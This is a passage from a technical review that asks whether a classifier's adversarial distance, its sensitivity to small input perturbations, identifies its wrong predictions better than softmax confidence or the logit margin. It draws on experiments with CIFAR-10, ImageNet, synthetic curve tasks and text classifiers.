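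The disagreements don't show which score is better at finding errors, because the comparison doesn't use the true labels. Ngnawé and colleagues say that a sensitivity score can't be used to tell whether a prediction is wrong, since a sensitive input may lie on either side of the boundary. This is right for a single input, as a nodule at distance 0.1 in the Gaussian example still has a 55% chance of a correct prediction. But the score can still help rank inputs by their risk of error, because the error rate in the same example falls from 45% at distance 0.1 to 2% at distance 2.

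### Directions in which real images hardly vary

In the Gaussian example, a nodule can move in only one direction, but an image can be changed in thousands. The smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label may be in a direction along which real images barely differ.

Suppose each scan also has a background pixel that is unrelated to the diagnosis and hardly varies, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A flawed classifier predicts malignant when x plus 20 times the pixel value is positive. Its accuracy is 83.7%, almost as high as before. But an adversary can change the pixel, so each nodule's L2 distance to the decision boundary is only about a twentieth of its margin. The ranking of the nodules doesn't change, because the same factor applies to all of them.

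The ranking fails when the factor varies. Suppose the pixel's weight is 20 for scans from one machine and 5 for scans from another. A nodule from the first machine with a margin of 1.5 has a distance of 0.075 and a 5% chance of being misclassified. A nodule from the second machine with a margin of 0.5 has a distance of 0.098 and a 27% chance. The second nodule is farther from the boundary but about five times as likely to be misclassified.

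Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes two hypothetical regions of error for MNIST, each on the far side of a flat boundary. The first boundary cuts across a direction in which the digits vary a great deal. The region behind it contains 1% of the digits, and its average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. The second boundary cuts across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, and the region behind it contains 0.01% of them, at an average distance of 0.084. A classifier that was wrong only in the second region would make a hundredth as many errors as one that was wrong only in the first, but it would be nearly 80 times as sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

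Experiments with random noise show how unusual adversarial directions are. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each successfully attacked image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to five times the attack's L2 size. The predicted class changed at least once for only 2.6% of these images. With perturbations of up to ten times the size, it changed at least once for 41%.

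Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε. A random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, and with δ = 10ε the bound is about one in ten million. In 2,000 tries, at most about one image in 5,000 should flip. The observed 41% is far higher, so either the attack often missed the smallest perturbation or the boundary bends around the images.

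There is evidence that the decision boundary bends. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the classifier's prediction for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They repeated the search at right angles to every direction already found until they had 50 perturbations per image. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the search exact, only the first direction would lead to it. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, an L2 perturbation of 0.25 changed the prediction for about 98 of the images along the first direction and about 89 along the tenth. The boundary also stayed close in directions that combine several of the 50. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples occupy small isolated pockets.

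Fifty directions are still few among 3,072, so a random perturbation has only about an eighth of its length within any given 50-dimensional subspace. This helps explain why noise has to be so large to flip a prediction. The experiments don't show how much real images vary along these directions. They also can't show whether errors lie closer to the boundary, because Paiton and colleagues measured only images that the networks classified correctly. Some papers, such as *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), define the distance to the boundary only for correctly classified inputs.

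### A model's total error and its average distance

Other research relates adversarial distance to a model's overall error rate. Gilmer and colleagues studied points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The task is to say which sphere a point lies on. Because the radius reveals the true class, one can look for the nearest point on the same sphere that the model gets wrong. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much larger than

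Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This holds for any model, however its errors are arranged. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole comes close to most points. With 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.14 for an error rate of 0.1%. Making a tenth of the errors thus allows the average distance to grow by only a third. The networks in the experiment came close to this limit.

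The theorem doesn't show which inputs are misclassified. It averages each input's distance to the nearest error, as defined by the true labels. That distance is zero for inputs that are already misclassified, so the average mostly describes correct predictions. In the networks that Gilmer and colleagues inspected, the distances were also tightly concentrated around their average, so they are of little use for ranking inputs. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, even though nearly every input was sensitive, with points on the inner sphere only 0.18 from an error on average.

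An average distance is compatible with any ranking of the errors. Suppose each of three invented models classifies ten images and makes one error. If distance means the size of the smallest flip, whatever the true label, all three can have the same average of 0.10:

| Model | Distance of the wrong prediction | Distance of each correct prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |
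| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |

For real images, the link between total error and average distance is loose. Gilmer and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. They also constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits but was five times as far away on average, so the error rate alone doesn't explain why the network was so sensitive.

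*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a claim about individual inputs. For each image, they found the level of Gaussian noise, σ, at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. In a linear model, an error rate of μ at noise level σ puts the nearest error at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original. At these values, noise has to be more than 20 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to make the model misclassify 1% of copies, which fits how rarely random noise five times as long changes the prediction. For most test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the nearest error that PGD found was close to the linear prediction.

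The relation holds for each image, but it concerns errors on noisy copies of that image. If the model already gets the clean image wrong, Ford and colleagues set σ to zero, so these images provide no evidence about how far clean errors lie from the boundary. Applying the relation to clean errors requires assuming that natural differences between images act like Gaussian noise around a typical member of each class. The nodule example makes this assumption, but the assumption fails for the background pixel, which hardly varies in real scans but which random noise would change as much as any other.

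A model whose boundary lies further from its inputs can still make more mistakes than another model. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training moved the boundary much further from the images, but the ResNet-50's error rate rose from 4.75% to 9.17%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness more generally. This doesn't refute the claim that, within a single model, inputs near the boundary are wrong more often, because each network's errors may still lie nearer to its boundary than its correct predictions do. Testing that claim requires distances for right and wrong predictions from the same model.

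## What experiments show about the distances of correct and wrong predictions

Several research groups have measured adversarial distances for correct and wrong predictions from the same network. In each case, the wrong predictions tended to lie closer to the decision boundary. How well distance identifies mistakes depends on how much the two sets of distances overlap, which varies a good deal between networks and datasets.

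### How the gap develops during training

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracked the distances during training. Its main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. After each epoch, the researchers used DeepFool to estimate L2 and L∞ distances for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. When DeepFool found no perturbation that changed the prediction, they added random noise to the image and tried again. This kept every image in the comparison but may have inflated some of the distances.

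The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training, even while the test error was still improving. Wrong predictions lay much closer to the boundary than correct ones, and their distances varied less. Both groups moved towards the boundary as training went on. A second network, trained on MNIST, behaved similarly. The paper's abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper presents results only for these two simple datasets and leaves the CIFAR-10 results to a later version.

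The suggested explanation is that the cross-entropy loss penalises wrong predictions, so training keeps pushing the boundary towards the images that the network gets wrong. Most images that were wrong after one epoch had also been wrong after the one before, so the boundary repeatedly approached the same images. Once it passes an image, the prediction becomes correct, but the image still lies very near the boundary. Training therefore also produces correct predictions with small distances, which makes them harder to tell apart from wrong ones. This explanation applies directly only to training images, because test images play no part in the loss, but the average distances of training and test images were about the same.

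### Accuracy, confidence and stability across the range

Qin and colleagues studied harder datasets and sorted the test images into ten groups by distance, covering the whole range. They measured L2 distances with the Carlini–Wagner attack for a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%). On all three datasets, accuracy rose with distance. Average confidence also rose, but it was higher than accuracy in every group, so the networks were overconfident.

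The overconfidence was generally worst among the sensitive images. Qin and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error. To calculate this error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if half of the predictions are in a bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half are in a bin with 60% and 56%, the error is 7 percentage points. The calibration error was close to zero for the images farthest from the boundary.

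Unlike on the other datasets, the most sensitive group on ImageNet had confidence relatively close to its accuracy. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting, but they didn't test this. Accuracy on ImageNet still rose with distance, as it did on the other datasets.

They also trained each network several times from random starting points. The predicted probabilities for sensitive images varied much more between these runs than those for other images. Some of this variation comes from the softmax function. With two classes, raising the logit margin from 0 to 1 raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 6 to 7 raises the confidence only from 0.998 to 0.999. Probabilities near the boundary would therefore vary more even if retraining changed every margin by the same amount. Still, the predicted class of a very sensitive image may depend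 on the random start.

### Why a fivefold gap leaves so much overlap

In Yan and Weng's ResNet-18, adversarial distance separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.83, even though the two groups' median distances differed fivefold. The groups overlap because distances within a group can differ by much more than a factor of five.

A simple model shows how wide the spread must be. Suppose that the logarithms of the distances follow a Gaussian distribution in each group, with the same standard deviation σ. Then

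AUROC = Φ( ln(m₁/m₂) / (σ√2) ),

where m₁ and m₂ are the medians for correct and wrong predictions, and Φ is the Gaussian probability function used in the previous section. The ratio of the medians is 5.3, so an AUROC of 0.829 requires a σ of about 1.24. Distances one standard deviation from the median then differ from it by a factor of about 3.5. Roughly two-thirds of the correct predictions would have distances between 2.6 and 31 (× 10⁻⁴), and two-thirds of the wrong ones between 0.5 and 5.8. If the factor were 1.5 instead of 3.5, the same medians would give an AUROC above 0.99.

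The overlap matters even more because correct predictions usually far outnumber wrong ones. If a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 images, it makes 500 errors. Flagging every image whose distance is below the median for wrong predictions catches 250 of them. In the Gaussian model, about 9% of the correct predictions, or roughly 850 images, also fall below this threshold. Fewer than one in four flagged images would be an error, even though the median distance to the boundary is five times smaller for errors than for correct predictions.

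Yan and Weng also found that wrong predictions lay closer to the boundary than correct ones for two other architectures, a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. For the networks they trained with their own method, they report how well distance ranked the errors. They estimated the distances using RR-BS with FGSM. FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that must be rejected to catch 95% of the errors.

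| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 97.6% | 0.9585 | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 95.7% | 0.9480 | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 82.1% | 0.8928 | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 76.4% | 0.8635 | 43.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.3% | 0.8465 | 53.1% |

Distance ranked errors less well on the datasets with more classes, probably in part because many of those classes are similar. ImageNet, for instance, has separate classes for many dog breeds, so a correctly classified image of a terrier can lie close to the boundary with another terrier breed.

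Catching 95% of the WideResNet's errors on CIFAR-10 requires setting aside about 16 of every 100 images. Catching the same share on ImageNet requires setting aside about 63, so the network's predictions can be used for only a little over a third of the images.

### What adversarial training changes

Because both groups' distances depend on how the network was trained, a different training method might reduce the overlap. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the original images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image within a budget ε:

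minimise over the network's weights: max CE(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and y the true label. This also penalises correct predictions if the boundary lies within ε of the image, so we should expect distances to grow.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* trained on Fashion-MNIST with half of the images in each batch replaced by versions perturbed by PGD. The average distance to the decision boundary stayed much higher than in ordinary training, but the L∞ distance for wrong predictions still fell as training continued. In the paper's interpretation, training balances two goals, keeping the boundary away from images that the network classifies correctly and moving it towards the mistakes. If so, adversarial training should make errors easier to detect.

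Yan and Weng's ResNet-18 results don't show such an improvement. They compared standard training with adversarial training and with a reversed version, which trains on the perturbation that makes the loss smallest instead of largest. The budget was only 0.001. The distances in the table are medians, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 0.8293 |
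| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 6.8 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.8246 |

Adversarial training lengthened the distances of both correct and wrong predictions, and reversed training shortened them, but neither improved the AUROC. Yan and Weng attribute this to each method treating correct and wrong predictions alike. However, adversarial training multiplied the median distance by 3.7 for correct predictions and by only 2.9 for wrong ones. Since the ratio between the medians grew but the AUROC did not improve, the distances within the groups must also have become more spread out. In the Gaussian model, this spread, σ, would have risen from 1.24 to 1.45.

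The results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 are quite different. They include Yan and Weng's own method, called radius-aware training. Lower AURC is better.

| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 ± 0.0069 | 1.88 ± 0.48 |
| Reversed | 0.9503 ± 0.0077 | 2.54 ± 0.61 |
| Radius-aware | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 1.60 ± 0.19 |

Here adversarial training raised the AUROC by 0.029, several times the standard deviation, and more than halved the AURC. If the method fails to help because it changes the distances of correct and wrong predictions alike, it should have failed here too. The two comparisons use different networks and may use different datasets, since the ResNet-18 figures are reported without a dataset name. Those figures also lack standard deviations, although random variation would have to be unusually large to hide a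 gain of 0.029.

Reversed training improved the WideResNet's AUROC almost as much as adversarial training, even though it was designed to have the opposite effect on distances, so longer distances can't fully explain the gain. Both methods train on slightly shifted images, which may make the network behave more regularly near each image and so make RR-BS more accurate. Yan and Weng's training recipe also includes Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. If the standard network was trained without Mixup, Mixup could explain part of the gain.

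### Training the two groups to separate

Radius-aware training treats correct and wrong predictions differently. For each training image, it adds a second term to the ordinary loss CE(x, y):

- if the network classifies x correctly, the largest value of CE(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε;
- if the network misclassifies x, the smallest value of CE(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For a malignant nodule that the network classifies correctly, the added term uses a copy of the scan with each pixel shifted by 0.001 in the direction that makes a benign classification more likely. The term trains the network to classify this copy as malignant too, which pushes the boundary away from the nodule.

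When the network misclassifies a malignant nodule as benign, training instead shifts the copy in the direction that makes it look more malignant. If the nodule is just on the wrong side of the boundary, the shift can move the copy to the correct side, and the added penalty is small. If the nodule is far on the wrong side, the copy is still misclassified and the penalty stays large. Training therefore penalizes mistakes far from the boundary more than mistakes close to it.

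The WideResNet ablation tests how much each part of the method contributes. Radius-aware training has the highest AUROC, but its lead over plain adversarial training is 0.0037, which is smaller than adversarial training's standard deviation of 0.0069. Its lead in AURC is also smaller than adversarial training's standard deviation. The results therefore don't establish that treating wrong predictions differently from correct ones helps.

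The special term for misclassified images may make little difference because large networks often classify nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly by the end of training. The term would then apply to very few images, and the method would become almost the same as adversarial training.

This network's accuracy was 97.60% with radius-aware training and 97.55% with standard training. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy, and the small budget probably explains why radius-aware training did not.

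### Errors near the true boundary

All of these distances are measured to the model's decision boundary. The argument for expecting errors near it depends on the model's boundary roughly following the true one, where the correct label changes. For photographs and scans, nobody knows exactly where the true boundary lies, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task whose true boundary can be computed.

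The network classifies 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from 1,200 random numbers, computes 100 points along it and checks whether the line through those points crosses itself. If the random numbers are changed slightly, the program can redraw the curve and recompute the correct label.

To estimate how far a drawing was from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats searched for a small change to these numbers that made the curve gain or lose a crossing. They ran PGD with nine limits on the size of the change, from 0.01875 to 4.8 in the L2 norm, and recorded the smallest limit at which the correct label changed. They took the gradients for PGD from a second network trained on a different type of curve, which made the search less likely to repeat the errors of the network they were studying.

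That network, a ResNet-34, had trained on 66 million drawings and classified 98.75% of the test drawings correctly. About 6% of ordinary test drawings lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the misclassified ones. By Bayes' rule, the network was wrong on about 11% of the drawings within this distance and 0.6% of the rest. Many of the misclassified curves had crossings that are hard for people to see too.

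The huge training set probably matters here. With about 33,000 training drawings, accuracy was only 89.35%. A network trained on less data may make more errors far from the true boundary because it has not learned the task as well.

This is strong evidence that a well-trained network makes many of its mistakes on truly borderline cases. It is weaker evidence about adversarial distance, which measures how much an image's pixels must change to reach the model's boundary. When Kindermans and Staats attacked the pixels directly, an L2 perturbation of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The successfully attacked drawings were about as far from the true boundary as drawings in general. Almost every drawing was close to the model's boundary, including those with obvious crossings.

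This doesn't rule out a link between the two distances. The attack had a fixed budget, so its success rate can't show whether easy drawings needed somewhat larger perturbations than difficult ones. Ranking the drawings by the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction might still have placed many of the errors near the top.

Training on noisy images brought the two boundaries closer together. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each pixel during training. The same attack then left accuracy at 92.84%. The drawings on which it still succeeded tended to lie near the true boundary, much like the ordinary errors, so a successful attack on this network was a much better sign of a difficult drawing.

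The benefit may be smaller for larger images. At 120 by 120 pixels, Kindermans and Staats doubled the attack's L2 size to keep the average change per pixel the same, and accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They note that noise training worked much better on their curves than in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Whether models agree on which images are sensitive

If sensitivity comes from the image itself, for example because it is ambiguous, the same images should be sensitive for different models. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the size of the smallest perturbation that changed a network's prediction. They estimated this size with a repeated form of FGSM in steps of 1/255. The rankings were consistent across random starting points, three methods of adversarial training and three network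 architectures.

Dong and colleagues found even better agreement when they ranked images by learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies a perturbed version of the image correctly. Images with small adversarial distances tended to have low learning stability. The least stable images often looked ambiguous or didn't seem to fit their labels well. This suggests that ambiguity makes some images sensitive for many models, and a model could also easily misclassify ambiguous images. But all of these networks had undergone adversarial training, and networks with ordinary training may agree less.

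Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested whether information from three networks could identify the attackable images of a fourth. Using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they called an image attackable if FGSM could flip the network's prediction with an L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.05. For each of the three networks, they trained a small detector to predict whether an image was attackable from the network's internal representation of it. They then averaged the three detectors' predictions and applied them to test images and a WideResNet that were not used to train the detectors.

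They compared the detectors with two simpler ones based on confidence. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are attackable with the share of attackable images that are flagged, and reported its best F1 over all thresholds. At the lowest threshold, a detector flags every image, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of images that are attackable. Its best F1 can't be lower than this, so the weakest detector's score sets an upper limit on p.

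This makes it possible to estimate how many images were attackable for the WideResNet but for none of the other three networks. The lowest F1 for finding them was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, so they made up at most about 0.3% and 0.9% of the test images, respectively. Such small shares are less surprising if nearly every image was attackable for at least one of the other three networks, since few images would then be left.

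A second test gives clearer evidence of agreement between the networks. Raina and Gales measured the WideResNet's distances again with PGD, a stronger attack, and lowered the threshold for an attackable image to 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the averaged detectors had an F1 of 0.797 for finding the WideResNet's attackable images, compared with at most 0.694 for flagging every image. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.907 and 0.882, a much smaller improvement. Sensitivity in the first three networks helped predict sensitivity in the fourth. The experiments didn't test whether the images that were sensitive for all four networks were also the ones they misclassified.

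The choice of attack had little effect on how the images ranked by distance. For each of the first three networks, Raina and Gales compared the distances found by FGSM with those found by five other attacks. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

Text is different because there is no single natural measure of how much a sentence has changed. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, used four language models and four attacks on film reviews labelled as positive or negative and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Each attack has its own rules for allowed rewrites, such as replacing a word only with a suitable synonym. The adversarial distance is the size of the smallest allowed rewrite that flips the prediction. One way to measure size is to represent the meaning of both versions as vectors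 and take one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

Both the rules and the measure can change which text counts as more sensitive. For example, the prediction for one review might flip after a single word change that noticeably alters the meaning, while the prediction for another flips only after three words are replaced with near-perfect synonyms. The first review is more sensitive if we count changed words, but the second is more sensitive if we compare meanings.

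Raina and Gales found little overlap between the texts most sensitive to one attack and those most sensitive to another, and a detector trained with one attack failed to find the texts sensitive to another. So even if distances measured with one attack rank a text classifier's errors well, distances measured with a different attack may rank them poorly.

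## Whether sensitivity adds anything to the model's own confidence

Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence as well as smaller adversarial distances. Confidence requires no extra computation, so distance is worth computing only if it helps to tell correct from wrong predictions among images with similar confidence.

### What distance could add

To first order, the linear formula for distance also applies to a deep network, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights:

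d(x) ≈ γ(x) / ‖∇γ(x)‖*,

where ∇γ(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Suppose two nodules both have a margin of 1.2, and so the same confidence. If the gradient norm is 24 for the first and 40 for the second, their distances are 0.05 and 0.03. With two classes, only such differences in the gradient norm can make the ranking by distance differ, to first order, from the ranking by confidence. The second nodule's smaller distance is useful only if the model misclassifies nodules with steep gradients more often than other nodules with the same margin.

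If the gradient norm is unrelated to errors, dividing the margin by it makes the ranking of predictions worse. Suppose the logarithm of the margin follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread for correct and wrong predictions, and the margin has an AUROC of 0.87. If the logarithm of the gradient norm has half that spread and varies independently of everything else, the AUROC of the distance (the margin divided by the gradient norm) is only 0.84.

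With three or more classes, the rankings by sensitivity and by confidence can also differ because of the other classes' logits. In any deep network, they can differ because the steepness changes between the image and the decision boundary. These differences help to find errors only if they too are related to correctness among images with the same confidence.

### Distance and confidence on the same network

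Yan and Weng scored each of their radius-trained networks by both distance and confidence, so differences in training can't affect the comparison. The distances are the same RR-BS estimates as before. Lower AURC is better.

| Dataset | Network | AUROC, distance | AUROC, confidence | AURC × 1000, distance | AURC × 1000, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 1.60 | 2.36 |
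| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 39.10 | 41.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 67.73 | 69.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 71.85 | 64.99 |

Distance clearly outperforms confidence only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet-110 on the same dataset, the difference in AURC is smaller than the standard deviation. On CIFAR-100, confidence has an equal or slightly higher AUROC, but distance has a lower AURC, so ranking by distance probably left fewer errors among the predictions ranked most reliable. On ImageNet, confidence is better on both measures, by many times the standard deviation.

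A more careful search might narrow the gap on ImageNet. FGSM follows a single direction that mixes the influence of all 999 rival classes, which may be a poor approximation of the direction to the nearest boundary. Yan and Weng compared their search methods only on CIFAR-10, where using PGD instead of FGSM raised the AUROC by 0.006.

They write that their method outperforms all confidence-based scores on every combination of dataset and network. If the method means ranking by distance, their ImageNet results contradict this. Distance on the radius-trained network does worse than confidence on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a lower AUROC (0.8465 against 0.8644) and a higher AURC (71.85 against 69.69). Radius-aware training followed by ordinary confidence has the best AUROC and AURC of the confidence-based scores on ImageNet, but that result doesn't support using distance as a score.

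Results for the ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 are mixed. They cover ODIN, a variant of confidence that divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each image slightly to raise the model's confidence.

| Score on the ordinary WideResNet | AUROC | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8980 ± 0.0123 | 4.43 ± 0.45 |
| ODIN | 0.9132 ± 0.0047 | 3.48 ± 0.05 |
| Distance | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 |

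Distance has the highest AUROC, but ODIN has the lowest AURC, the measure Yan and Weng treat as most important. The distance figures come from a separate experiment, apparently on the same network. The training method mattered more than the choice of score. Radius training lowered the AURC of confidence from 4.43 to 2.36, and replacing confidence with distance on the radius-trained network lowered it further to 1.60, so the change in training accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total improvement.

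Yan and Weng's tuning may also favour distance. They chose each score's settings on a random 20% of the test images, which for the WideResNet include only about 49 errors. ODIN's settings had to be chosen from 180 combinations, so one could easily have scored best by chance. Distance has only a temperature to tune, with 15 options. Needing less tuning is a practical advantage, but some of distance's lead may come from the other scores being poorly tuned.

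The score reported as confidence differs slightly from the confidence a model outputs with its prediction, because it was computed after the same kind of image shift as ODIN uses, with a tuned step size that could be zero. A shift of a given size raises confidence most where the model is steep, so this score may already include some information about steepness. It also needs a gradient, which removes most of its speed advantage. On the same hardware, it processed 952 images per second, compared with 825 for RR-Fast.

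### When the margin can stand in for the distance

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the logit margin and the adversarial distance rank images in the same order. In such a model, the two scores have the same AUROC for finding errors, so there is no reason to measure the distance.

"Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free" proves that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget ε, some threshold on the margin perfectly separates the images that can flip within ε from those that can't. If a model isn't margin-consistent, some image has a larger margin than another but is closer to the decision boundary. When ε is between their two distances, only the closer image can flip. Because that image has the larger margin, no threshold on the margin puts both images on the correct side.

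In most of the 32 adversarially trained networks discussed earlier, the margin and sensitivity agreed fairly closely. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the margin's AUROC for identifying the images whose predicted class could flip was 0.93 to 0.98 in 30 of the networks, and 0.67 and 0.83 in the other two. The level of agreement did not depend on the network's accuracy under attack.

This agreement limits what distance can add. Two scores can differ in AUROC only if they rank some pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in opposite orders. In those 30 networks, margin and distance disagree on the order of roughly 8% to 16% of all pairs. If they disagree equally often on pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, and distance ranks 60% of the disputed pairs correctly, its AUROC would be only about 0.02 to 0.03 higher than margin's.

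Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin-consistency arises when the network's internal features preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. A linear layer computes the margin from these features, so the margin would then be roughly proportional to the distance. For the two exceptions, they trained a small additional network to estimate distance from the features, using 5,000 training images with measured distances. This raised the agreement (Kendall's τ) from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other. The features of these two networks therefore contain information about distance that the margin lacks, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test whether this helps to find errors.

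A network without adversarial training may be much less regular near each image, so its margin may be a poorer substitute for distance.

### What a flip implies about the logits

Kalita and Singh derive a related result that holds for any classifier and any change to the input. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when someone edits an image. If the edit flips the prediction, then

γ(x) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

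The prediction flips only if the fall in the predicted class's logit and the rise in a rival's add up to at least the margin γ. For a given length of Δ, this sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, which gives the factor √2.

The nodule with logits of 2.0 for malignant and 0.8 for benign has a margin of 1.2. If blurring the scan changes these logits by −0.7 and +0.6, they become 1.3 and 1.4, and the prediction flips to benign. The length of Δ is 0.92, and √2 times that is 1.30, which is larger than the margin, as the inequality requires. An edit with a Δ of length 0.7 could not flip this prediction, because √2 times 0.7 is 0.99.

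Whether an edit causes a flip thus depends on the margin and on how the edit moves the logits. The margin is already known from the model's output, so only the movement can add information. Kalita and Singh use this to give a condition under which stability is redundant. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, the movement of the logits is independent of whether the prediction is correct. Then, once the logits are known, stability doesn't change the probability that the prediction is correct, and no score that combines stability with the logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone.

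If a stability score or adversarial distance is independent of correctness among images with the same logits, it adds no information about correctness beyond the logits. It could still predict mistakes better than softmax confidence, which isn't necessarily the best score computed from the logits, by recovering information in them that confidence leaves out.

### Tests with mild edits

Kalita and Singh applied six mild edits to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slight increases in brightness and contrast, weak noise, blur and JPEG compression. "Label stability" is the share of edits that leave the predicted class unchanged. Their main measure, the consistency score, combines label stability with how little the confidence changes. They compared both scores with confidence and the logit margin in 201 evaluations on unmodified test images from four datasets. The table gives the average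 AUROC for finding errors. "Frozen" networks had learned their features on ImageNet, and only their last layer was trained on the new data.

| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
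| Thirteen varied architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence predicted mistakes better than the consistency score did in every model family. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score's AUROC was lower by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and computing it took 8 to 15 times as long. The gap was smaller, at 0.016, for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, but the consistency score had the higher AUROC in only 3 of those 42 evaluations.

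The figures for label stability are low partly because its scale is coarse. With six edits, it can take only seven values, and most images tie at the highest one. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely above chance, compared with 0.773 for the margin. Adversarial distance is continuous, so it doesn't have this weakness.

Averaging the model's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image is a better use of the extra computation. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939, but it made no difference on the thirteen varied architectures.

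To test the redundancy condition directly, Kalita and Singh sorted the images from each of the 84 evaluations of frozen networks into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the average movement of the logits separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. At a given margin, the edits moved the logits of correct and wrong predictions by about the same amount. Adding this movement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

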